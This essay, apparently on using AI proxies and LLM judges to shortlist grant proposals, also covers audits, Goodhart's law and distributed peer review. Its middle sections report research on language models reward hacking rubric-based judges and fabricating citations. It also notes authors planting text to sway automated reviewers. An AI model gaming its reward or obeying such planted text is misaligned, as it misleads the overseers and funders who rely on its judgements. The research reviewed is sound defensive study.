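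The system went live in 2023, when it flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The reviewers rescued 35 and confirmed the removal of the other 63. One of the rescued proposals reached the interviews. None of the 65 proposals rescued over the two years won a grant, though rescues might still be worthwhile on fairness grounds.

The saving was 63 full reviews, or 13 percent. Many of the reviewers doubted that this was worth the trouble in a programme of this size, which Science|Business also reported. The reviewers also worried that being told an algorithm had flagged a proposal would make them more likely to reject it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that this pressure is real, and they regard the lack of any appeal for rejected applicants as a major concern.

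The 2022 trial could reveal mistaken rejections because every proposal still went through the normal process. In 2023, the 63 removed proposals never had a full review, so nobody knows how many might have won. Funders usually lack this information once they start using a proxy.

### Auditing the rejected proposals

A funder can keep some of what the parallel trial provided by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to its senior reviewers. These audits work best if the reviewers don't know which proposals were rejected, so the funder can mix them in with the shortlisted ones, ask for the same half-hour reading of each, and let them all compete for grants on equal terms.

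The hypothetical funder might reserve 24 of its 240 readings for audits to find out whether the proxy works, and another 24 for unusual proposals, leaving 192 for the top of the proxy's ranking. Even if none of the 48 reserved readings led to a grant, the gain would fall only from 0.97 to 0.95 with the stronger proxy, and from 0.86 to 0.81 with the weaker one.

Counting the excellent proposals found in the audits is a poor way to tell whether the proxy is missing them. With the weaker proxy and a shortlist of 240, 27 of the reviewers' 50 favourites would be among the 760 rejected. A random 24 of those 760 would contain fewer than one favourite on average, and none about 42 percent of the time. An audit that found none would therefore be weak evidence that the proxy had missed none.

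Comparing average scores is more informative. The reviewers' scores for the 192 shortlisted proposals should exceed their scores for the audited ones by about 1.1 standard deviations if the proxy's correlation is 0.6, by about 0.5 if it is 0.3, and by nothing if the proxy is useless. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.4. If the funder expected a strong proxy, one year's audits would show that it had stopped working, but they would often fail to distinguish a weak proxy from a useless one. Pooling the audits from several rounds narrows the margin, as long as the proxy and the applicants have not changed much. A funder using a proxy for the first time should probably double the number of audits, or run the proxy in parallel with its usual review for a year, as "la Caixa" did.

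### Sending unusual cases to a person

Random audits estimate how often the proxy is wrong, but they rarely catch any particular mistake. The other 24 reserved readings should go to the proposals whose proxy scores are least trustworthy.

Gong and colleagues' results suggest that low confidence in a proxy's score is one reason to defer to a person. Disagreement between several proxies is another, although it does not always identify strong proposals. In 2023, only one of the proposals flagged by just one or two of the "la Caixa" models reached the interviews, and it was not funded.

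Neither signal is reliable for a proposal unlike anything in the training data, because several models trained on the same proposals can all be confidently wrong about it. The funder should check for such proposals separately. It could measure how similar each proposal's text is to the closest few in the training set and send the least similar to a reviewer. It could also send reviewers any proposal that comes from a new field, combines methods in ways the programme has not funded before, or has merit that depends on facts missing from the text, such as access to a particular instrument.

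The reviewer needs enough time to understand an unusual proposal. In the "la Caixa" trial, two people looked only briefly at each of the unconventional winners and agreed that it should be removed. If the hypothetical funder spent twelve hours on one verdict, it would use up the time for all 24 deferral readings, so half an hour on each, followed by a longer look at one or two, may be the best it can do.

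### Why the winners disappoint

The shortlisted proposals that reviewers score highest will usually turn out worse than their scores suggest, even if the reviewers are unbiased on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each one's value with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be 0.85, and a person who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by that amount. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which the disappointment rises to about 2 with 30 options.

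The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then more often chosen, but it doesn't disappear quickly. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler report that a simulation error made their original figures too low. If the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published.

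In the worked case, the 50 proposals chosen from the stronger proxy's shortlist have scores averaging 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, but their true values average 0.97. If the funder promised its board results in line with the scores, it would overstate them by a factor of two. It might then blame its reviewers for a shortfall that selection alone would produce.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, using Bayes' rule. With normal distributions, this means *shrinking* each score towards the average:

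shrunk score = average + reliability × (score − average)

If every score is equally reliable and shrinks toward the same average, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes expectations more realistic. The ranking can change when reliability differs. Suppose single marks average 5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.36. One reviewer gives proposal A a 7, which shrinks to 5.7. Three reviewers give proposal B an average of 6.5. An average of three marks has a reliability of 0.63, so B's score shrinks less, to 5.9, and B moves ahead of A.

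Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the correction depends on a starting average that someone must choose. The funder can estimate this average from its own readings, but using only the shortlist would make it too high. Each of the 24 audited proposals represents about 33 rejected ones, so it should count 33 times as much as a shortlisted proposal. The funder could also use a separate average for each field or type of institution, but an excellent applicant from a group with a poor record would then lose marks because of other people's proposals.

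Shrinking scores is more appropriate for awarding grants than for choosing which proposals to read. A proposal in an unfamiliar field may have a high but unreliable proxy score. Its shrunk score will be mediocre, which is a good reason not to fund it unread. But the uncertainty makes reading it more valuable, because the reviewer might find that it is excellent.

### Detecting drift and retraining

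A proxy that worked last year can fail this year because the applicants, the reviewers or the proxy itself has changed. The European Research Council's wider eligibility rules, for example, let in applicants at career stages that older training data would not cover. Applicants may also start tailoring their proposals to the proxy once they know about it.

Three cheap checks help to tell these causes apart:

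- **Changes in the proposals:** the funder compares the new round's proxy scores, lengths, subjects and similarity to the training set with those of earlier rounds. A sharp change is a reason to audit more.
- **Changes in the proxy:** it scores the same 50 or so old proposals each year. A frozen model should give the same scores, while a commercial LLM may not if its provider has updated it.
- **Changes in the reviewers:** it asks them to mark a few old proposals again. If their marks have moved in a consistent direction, their standards have probably changed.

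The gap between shortlisted and audited proposals then shows whether the change has made the proxy less useful. Because one year's estimate of the gap is imprecise, a modest fall in it is a reason to collect more audits before replacing anything.

The "la Caixa" Foundation plans to retrain its models every year, adding data from the latest call. But proposals the system removed have no peer review scores, and the Foundation expects to treat them as examples of weak proposals, with its reviewers helping to curate the data. If the models wrongly reject an unfamiliar kind of proposal and two reviewers agree after a brief look, the next version will be trained on that rejection, which could make the mistake permanent.

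The hypothetical funder should train only on proposals that a senior reviewer has read, including the audited ones, and treat the rest as unknown. Retraining after each round makes sense, since Gong and colleagues' older management data produced a less accurate model for recent papers. But the new version should replace the old one only if it does better on recently reviewed proposals that neither was trained on. That test should include some audited proposals, because shortlisted proposals alone would leave out most of the range that the proxy has to sort. If the funder changes its priorities, it should collect new ratings under the new criteria without waiting for the next round. Until it has enough of them, it should let its reviewers read a random selection or use the old proxy only to remove proposals that would be weak under either set of criteria.

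## What goes wrong when people or models optimise for the proxy

A funder usually tests a proxy on proposals whose writers weren't trying to score well on it. That changes when applicants learn that a model decides which proposals get read, or when someone trains a language model to write proposals that score well. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result can be overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

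### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise, as the optimizer's curse does. A proposal might rank first partly because its wording happens to resemble an earlier successful proposal's. But with ordinary bell-shaped noise, higher-scoring proposals are still better on average.

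In *extremal* Goodhart, a pattern that held for ordinary proposals breaks down for extreme ones. Suppose that in past rounds, plans with six experiments were usually better thought out than plans with two, and the model learned to give higher scores to plans with more experiments. It might then give its highest score to a plan with forty, which nobody could finish on a three-year grant. The reviewers had never marked such a plan, so nothing in the training data corrected the mistake.

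*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Careful researchers often calculate how many participants their study needs. If a funder makes this calculation compulsory, every application will contain one and scores will rise, but the applicants will be no more careful.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. An applicant who learns that the model gives higher scores to bold claims about impact can add some. A laboratory with ten sincere ideas can also exploit the model without exaggerating, by submitting the one the model would score highest.

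The four forms often occur together, and no inexact proxy can avoid the first. How much harm they do depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether extreme optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal. A test on a few dozen ordinary proposals reveals little about that tail, because it will probably include none of the worst errors.

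### Where gains turn into losses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the measurement that most later work builds on, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required far too many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the "gold" reward. They compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model using this score, trained smaller reward models on the comparisons, optimised answers against the smaller models, and measured how the gold reward changed.

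One way to optimise is *best-of-n* selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The average gold reward of the chosen answers followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. Quality peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

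Suppose an applicant has a language model draft n proposals and submits the one that the funder's proxy scores highest. The results below use invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, and give quality in standard deviations above the average draft.

| Drafts (n) | Distance (d) | Quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
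| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 drafts is hardly better than choosing from four, though the winner's proxy score would be much higher. Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 drafts. Doubling β to 0.5 moves the peak to about six drafts and halves its height, while halving β to 0.125 moves it to about 24 million drafts and doubles its height. A funder won't know its proxy's β, so it can't tell in advance which case applies.

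Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They improved with four times as much data, but not with four passes over the same data. Their models were small and are now old, so a current one probably needs less. Still, 240 readings offer little protection against applicants who can generate thousands of drafts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments gave no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, so a funder can't look up how many readings would be enough.

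The gold reward is also only a stand-in for raters' choices. Gao and colleagues note that their results leave out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want. For a funder, the curve therefore describes reviewers' present verdicts. Quality as measured by their considered verdicts or by research outcomes could start to fall after much less optimisation.

### Models trained against judges and rubrics

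Many developers now train language models on scores from an LLM judge that checks each answer against a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and biases, such as one towards long or flattering answers. The noise tends to cancel out over many answers but the biases don't, so a model can raise its score by exploiting them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

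Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Some training runs used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results. As training went on, the researchers counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the judge had newly marked as met.

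| | Cheap judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
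| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The quality ratings in the last two rows come from judges who did not see the rubric. They rated the trained model's answers below the untrained model's in all four runs.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They passed an answer that met only part of a requirement, credited an answer with a claim it never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. A judge of proposals might likewise mark "names a control group and justifies it" as met when the applicant had only named one. The cheaper judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of the three kinds was almost the same.

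Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material.

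Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary these weights to test whether the imbalance caused the decline, and language models, not doctors, gave the final ratings. The explanation is still plausible, and many grant checklists have the same imbalance. A checklist can easily require a data plan, a risk assessment and a statement of impact, but it is much harder to list every way a plan can be pointless.

### Which remedies helped

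In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of its criteria at each training step. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that took no part in training. Using the full rubric, their largest model's score from that judge on science questions peaked at 67.5 percent, then fell by 21.5 points as training continued. When they dropped half the criteria, it fell by 16.4 points. Over the last third of training, dropping half the criteria raised the average score by 7 points on science questions and 2 on medical ones, but it did not improve the smallest model's score on medical questions.

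Stopping training at the peak would have preserved more of the science score than dropout did. Late in training, the score averaged 50.4 percent without dropout and 57.4 percent with half the criteria dropped. The latter is 10 points below the peak the model reached earlier without dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much per answer, so they used it only every 20 steps. A funder that trains a proposal generator could use its senior reviewers the same way, showing them a few proposals from each stage and stopping when their marks level off.

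Collecting new labels as the model changes also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, again using a large reward model in place of human raters. In each round they collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Overoptimisation fell from round to round, but for most methods the improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. A funder should therefore collect ratings of the proposals that applicants write after it introduces the proxy, and add them to the old ones.

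Gao and colleagues had predicted this kind of limit. Their curve for reinforcement learning gives the gold reward at distance d as d(α − β log d). Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Fresh labels therefore reduce only the losses that β describes, and a high score can still be partly luck.

An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which such cautious combinations substantially reduced overoptimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but still failed where every member had the same weakness. The "la Caixa" Foundation's three models, for example, all flagged a proposal that went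 on to win a grant.

Correcting a single known bias may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a correction for answer length did not reduce it and may have made it worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts, on the grounds that remedies applied during training leave the faults in place. The two approaches can be combined.

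A separate quality check may have the largest effect. In *TIGER*, removing the quality judge did more damage than removing the taste score. These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't reliably rank the remedies. A separate check is most likely to help when it covers something the proxy doesn't measure, such as whether the references in a proposal exist.

### Rewarding citations without checking them

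Language models often invent references, and an invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training might encourage this. The study registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance and put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. Some had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. In those models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 percent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect.

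When models without post-training were asked for citations, their fabrication rate fell from 9 to 1 percent. This fall was less robust, because after Naboulsi added three more models, one of them without post-training and prone to fabricate, asking for citations hardly changed the average rate for models without post-training.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only four features of an answer's citations: how many there were, whether their format was correct, and how plausible the authors' names and the publications looked. It preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86 percent of pairs, but in only 52 percent of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded the number of citations rather than how plausible they looked.

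The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is strong, but the second half is less certain. Naboulsi added the equal-count check after finding that the registered control was too loose. Of the check's 904 pairs, 856 were ties, probably because most of those answers contained no citations. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the post-trained answer 38 times, so appearance may have mattered when there were citations to compare. Naboulsi also acknowledges that the study can't show that rewards caused the fabrication, because that would require changing the reward during training. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something.

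A funder's proxy could learn the same preference if the proposals its reviewers liked had long reference lists. Checking the references would help, but automatic checks make mistakes. In a sample of 50 citations, database lookups agreed with a human check 46 percent of the time, and adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96 percent. On a harder sample with more fabrications, the combined system caught 78 percent of them, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real. A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to look at the reference, but not to reject the proposal automatically.

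### Applicants who write for the proxy

Most applicants who use AI are probably trying to write a clearer proposal, not to trick anyone, but polish can still make a proxy less accurate. Suppose a proxy gives equal weight to a plan's content and the polish of its writing. Content correlates at 0.4 with the value of the research, and polish correlates at 0.3 because able researchers also tend to write well. If content and polish are related only through their link to value, the combined score correlates at 0.47 with value.

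If some applicants then start using AI and others don't, polish may depend mostly on who used it. If polish is no longer related to value but varies as much as before, the proxy's correlation falls to 0.28. Once every application is equally polished, writing no longer affects the ranking and the correlation recovers to 0.40. On these assumptions, the proxy performs worst while only some applicants use AI. A funder can shorten this period by retraining the proxy on recent proposals, so that it gives polish less weight. Researchers who write in a second language also benefit from AI, because they no longer lose marks for their English.

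Applicants can optimise more deliberately if they have access to the proxy. When a funder uses a commercial language model as its judge, anyone can ask the same model to score many drafts and submit the one it scores highest. A private reward model is harder to exploit, but applicants learn something about it from every score they receive. Keeping the scores secret makes decisions harder to explain or appeal, so the funder could publish its criteria and have people write the reasons for rejection. Some authors have inserted text intended to influence automated reviewers, and a funder should screen for this before a model reads any proposals.

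### Many funders, one judge

If many funders use the same model, they will all make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse a simple version of this problem in which two employers hire from the same pool. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a shared algorithm. They prove that each employer can be better off choosing the algorithm because it is more accurate, even though the two would make better hires overall if both used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second employer chooses from the same ranking as the first, with the same errors, whereas its own evaluators would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

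The same thing can happen to a proposal that goes to several funders. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 30 percent chance with each of three funders that judge independently. Its chance of winning at least one grant is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If all three adopt a better model that approves 40 percent of such proposals, but they then always reach the same verdict, the chance falls to 40 percent.

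Real panels are less independent than this, since the same specialists advise many funders and may share prejudices. Monoculture may therefore do less harm than the example suggests. But choosing models from different companies may not add much independence either. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges came from the same company but differed greatly in accuracy, and they still failed in the same ways. Before relying on different models, funders could take proposals that reviewers liked and measure how often the models reject the same ones.

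### Novelty and feedback loops

Unusual work is at particular risk because human reviewers may already mark it down, and a model trained on their marks will learn any such penalty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 researchers and collected 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores, since unfamiliar ideas often fail, and the study did not track how the research turned out. The penalty isn't universal, as the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel.

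A proxy can make its own bias worse. Suppose unusual proposals are 10 percent of applications and are as good as the rest, but the proxy shortlists them at half the rate of the others. They will make up 5.3 percent of the shortlist. If applicants copy the mix of proposals that got through, the share falls to 2.7 percent of the next shortlist and 1.4 percent of the one after that. Real applicants adapt more slowly, but retraining the proxy on each shortlist also gives it fewer unusual proposals to learn from.

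Random audits would keep some unusual proposals in the training data, but only if researchers still submit them. To encourage that, the funder has to award some grants to unusual work and make those awards visible to applicants. It should also track how varied the applications are, because the proxy's agreement with reviewers could stay high, or even rise, as the proposals become more alike.

### Do a few senior reviewers narrow a field too?

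A small group of trusted people can cause the same loop without any model. Some people in AI safety worry that research there counts as good if high-status researchers approve of it, and that people gain status by doing the kind of research those researchers approve of. If so, researchers would learn to aim for recognition instead of progress, and the next generation of reviewers would have the same taste as the last. One suggested remedy is to have assessors compare anonymous proposals point by point, which would at least make it harder to reward reputation.

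Human reviewers have an accidental advantage in being inconsistent. Suppose the reviewers' settled opinion puts a proposal one standard deviation above average, and a funder backs the top 5 percent. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.36, the proposal has about a 10 percent chance of scoring above the cut-off in one reading, and about a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in three independent readings. A perfectly consistent copy of the reviewers' opinion would reject it every time. That consistency saves money for better work if the opinion is right, but if the opinion reflects a shared prejudice, it removes the only chance unconventional proposals had of being funded.

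A few senior reviewers probably narrow a field, and a proxy that copies them is likely to narrow it further, because it applies their taste to more decisions and keeps applying it after they change their minds. The hypothetical funder could limit this by training a separate model on each of its four reviewers and letting each model choose a quarter of the shortlist. That would preserve the reviewers' disagreements, although 60 readings per reviewer is very little training data.

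## Spreading the reading over more reviewers, lotteries and AI-written reviews

Instead of training a proxy, a funder can recruit more reviewers, make some choices by lottery, or have a language model write reviews. None of these requires senior reviewers' ratings to start with, and funders and conferences have tried all three on real applications or papers.

### Applicants who review one another

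In *distributed peer review*, everyone who applies must also review some of the other applications. Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed it in *Telescope time without tears*, after one of them, an astronomer, was given three weeks to assess 113 telescope applications. In their scheme, each applicant ranks m applications from the same subfield. First place earns an application m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none. Since m people rank each application, the highest possible total is m(m − 1), and dividing by this gives a score from 0 to 1. If an applicant fails to return a ranking, their own application is disqualified.

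The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, so nobody's load increases when more people apply. Someone who submits five applications has to review five batches. This arrangement is more attractive now that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, a British public funder, use generative AI to prepare their bids, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*.

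### The temptation to mark rivals down

Applicants in such a scheme are judging their competitors. Merrifield and Saari's answer is to reward those whose rankings match the consensus. They ask each applicant to predict how the community would rank the applications, then calculate

Q = 1 − (sum of differences in rank) / (m²/2, rounded down)

Suppose the overall result puts four applications in the order A, B, C, D. A reviewer who swaps A and B is wrong by one place on each, so Q is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. One who reverses the whole list gets 1 − 8/8 = 0. Applicants with a high Q move up a few places in the final ranking, and those with a low Q move down.

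In a simulation with 100 applications, this worked well even when 5 percent of reviewers deliberately reversed their lists and another 10 percent ranked at random. But the simulation assumed that competent reviewers confuse only applications within ten places of each other, which implies that two of them would order about 90 percent of pairs the same way. Real reviewers agree far less, so many honest ones would get a low Q and lose places.

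Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, criticise a US National Science Foundation pilot that gave reviewers bonus points for agreeing with the consensus. They argue that the bonus also encourages reviewers to guess what others think instead of giving their own opinion. A reviewer who sees merit in an unusual proposal then does better by not saying so. Without the bonus, though, she can improve her own proposal's chances by marking rivals down.

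Dividing the applicants into groups removes both incentives. Each group reviews only proposals from other groups, and the funder fixes the number of grants per group in advance, so a reviewer's marks can't affect her own chances. Fixed quotas are unfair if one group is stronger. Aziz and colleagues therefore have each reviewer divide one point among the proposals she reads, and set each group's quota by its share of the points. She has to give the whole point to other groups, so she can't raise her own group's share.

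The drawback is that the best-qualified reader of a proposal may be in the same group as its author. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (2022) studies this loss of expertise and cites a controlled experiment in which people marked strategically when they were competing.

In a large round, one person can gain little by cheating. An applicant to the hypothetical funder who reads eight of the 1,000 proposals will see, on average, 0.4 proposals that would otherwise win. Even if she gets one rejected, the grant will almost always go to somebody else. In a call with 20 applicants and one grant, she would read almost half of her rivals' proposals and be much more tempted to cheat.

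### Trials at an observatory and two funders

ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, has used distributed review for most of its proposals since 2021. Before that, each panel member assessed about 100 proposals. Now about 1,000 reviewers a year rank ten proposals each without meeting. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals.

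About 26 percent of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 56 to 57 percent of the time, about as often as ALMA's panel members had before they met. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to between 63 and 71 percent, but it may not have raised agreement between panels.

Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, 56 percent agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.2 for one reviewer and about 0.7 for the average of ten. Agreement barely varied with seniority, ranging from 55.7 to 56.9 percent across all combinations of career stages, including students.

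Distributed review also left the range of subjects among the top proposals unchanged, with an average of 87 percent of the subject keywords that applicants used appearing among the top 15 percent of proposals in both systems. In a survey, reviewers rated each other's written comments without seeing the ranks, and called 54 percent high quality and 10 percent low quality. Only a fifth of reviewers responded, and they were more diligent than the rest. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it switched to distributed review, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't isolate the effect of either change.

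The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany made a cleaner comparison by having both applicants and a panel judge the same 140 humanities proposals. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, report that the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose 11, with only three in common. Random selection would give about 0.8 in common on average. The applicants and the panel agreed more about which proposals were worth considering. The panel's shortlist of 70 included nine of the applicants' ten choices, and eight of the ten were among the 42 proposals in the panel's final discussion. No second panel judged the proposals, so it is unknown whether two panels would have agreed more. The Foundation funded all 18 proposals that were chosen by either method, so it can eventually compare their results, but with so few projects it could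 detect only a very large difference.

Distributed review took six weeks instead of 13 to 14, but it moved a lot of work onto applicants. Each proposal received a median of 12.33 hours of attention, compared with 45 minutes to four hours from the panel. Dementia Researcher, which republished the evaluators' account, gives a total of 1,387 reviews, about ten per proposal, so each review took roughly an hour and a quarter. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, 83 percent of applicants who won funding and 60 percent of those who didn't were positive about applying under the same system again.

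British results are similar. *A year in metascience* (UK Metascience Unit, 2025) reports that the unit's trial cut about three months from the process, making it 53 to 65 percent faster. The reliability of the average score rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has since extended the method. UKRI (2026) asks each applicant to a social science pilot to review six to ten applications. In a £5 million biology scheme described in UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* survey, applicants' reviews determined which proposals went to an expert panel. A trained proxy is used for the same kind of shortlisting.

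### Are applicants good enough judges?

Whether applicants would choose better than a proxy and four senior reviewers depends on how closely the applicants' shared opinion correlates with a proposal's value. The shortlisting example assumed that a senior reviewer's single reading correlates at 0.5 with value and that 64 percent of the variance in such readings is random error. On those assumptions, the senior reviewers' settled opinion, with random error averaged out, would correlate with value at 0.5/√0.36 = 0.83.

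Suppose all 1,000 applicants read eight proposals each, and a single reading has a reliability of 0.2. The average of eight marks then has a reliability of 0.67, so its correlation with value is √0.67 = 0.82 times that of the applicants' settled opinion. If that opinion is as good as the senior reviewers', which means a correlation of 0.83 with value, funding the top 50 gains 0.83 × 0.82 × 2.06 = 1.40 standard deviations. Shortlisting with the weaker proxy gained about 1.12 under the same assumption. If the applicants' opinion correlates with value at only 0.5, the gain from using their marks falls to 0.84. The two methods gain the same amount when that correlation is about 0.67.

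None of these trials measured that correlation. ALMA's applicants were mostly working astronomers, and their agreement with senior colleagues suggests that the two groups have similar taste. In AI safety, many applicants are newcomers, and a funder relies on a few senior people because it doubts that everyone else can tell good work from fashionable work. Averaging the scores of eight newcomers reduces their individual errors but not any preference they share for fashionable work.

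Eight readings by each applicant also take more time, 4,000 hours in total at half an hour per reading or 10,000 at the Volkswagen pace, compared with 120 hours of senior time. But they produce 8,000 marks, compared with the 240 that the funder could otherwise use for training. A model trained on them would learn the applicants' taste, which the funder could check against a sample of senior readings before using the model.

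### Drawing lots

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers sort the proposals, then a random draw decides among some of them. In the version the UK Metascience Unit tested, only fundable applications near the budget cut-off enter the draw. The British Academy uses a wider draw for its research grants of up to £10,000. Every application that experts judge to pass a quality threshold has the same chance.

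The argument for a draw is that it avoids ranking applications that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. Even at the higher of the two reliabilities considered earlier, panels would on average put applications at the 8th and 10th percentiles in the right order only about 53 percent of the time. A funder that rejects one and tells its author that the other was better claims a precision it lacks. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, list other reasons funders give, including less bias, less work and more support for unusual research.

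But 53 percent is still better than 50, and a lottery discards information the funder has already paid for. How much it discards depends on which proposals enter. Suppose senior reviewers have read all 1,000 proposals once, and their scores correlate at 0.5 with the proposals' value.

| How the funder awards 50 grants | Gain in average value |
|---|---|
| Top 50 by score | 1.03 |
| Top 30 by score, then 20 drawn from the next 40 | 1.01 |
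| All 50 drawn from the top 100 | 0.88 |
| All 50 drawn from the top 300 | 0.58 |
| All 50 drawn from everyone | 0 |

The narrow draw loses almost none of the gain, and the wide one loses nearly half. So both sides are partly right, and how many applicants enter the draw matters more than whether to hold one. A funder whose quality threshold lets through almost a third of applicants should probably raise the threshold or choose among those who pass by score.

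A lottery limited to proposals near the funding line also saves little senior time, because someone still has to read every proposal to find out which ones are near the line. It mainly spares the panel from arguing over near ties. It can also reduce the effect of a prejudice that reviewers share. After two rounds, the British Academy reported a "notable" increase in awards to candidates from ethnic minorities, according to Times Higher Education. This would be expected if ranking had held those candidates back, although a rise in applications from the same groups could also have contributed. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that the evidence so far is too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

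### Golden tickets

A *golden ticket* lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. It addresses a problem that Wu (2023) describes in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*. When money is short, the cut-off is close to the best possible score, so one hostile review can stop a proposal from being funded even if every other reviewer admires it. On the NIH scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, a proposal with three scores of 1 and one of 6 averages 2.25. If the cut-off is 2, it loses to a proposal that all four reviewers scored 2.

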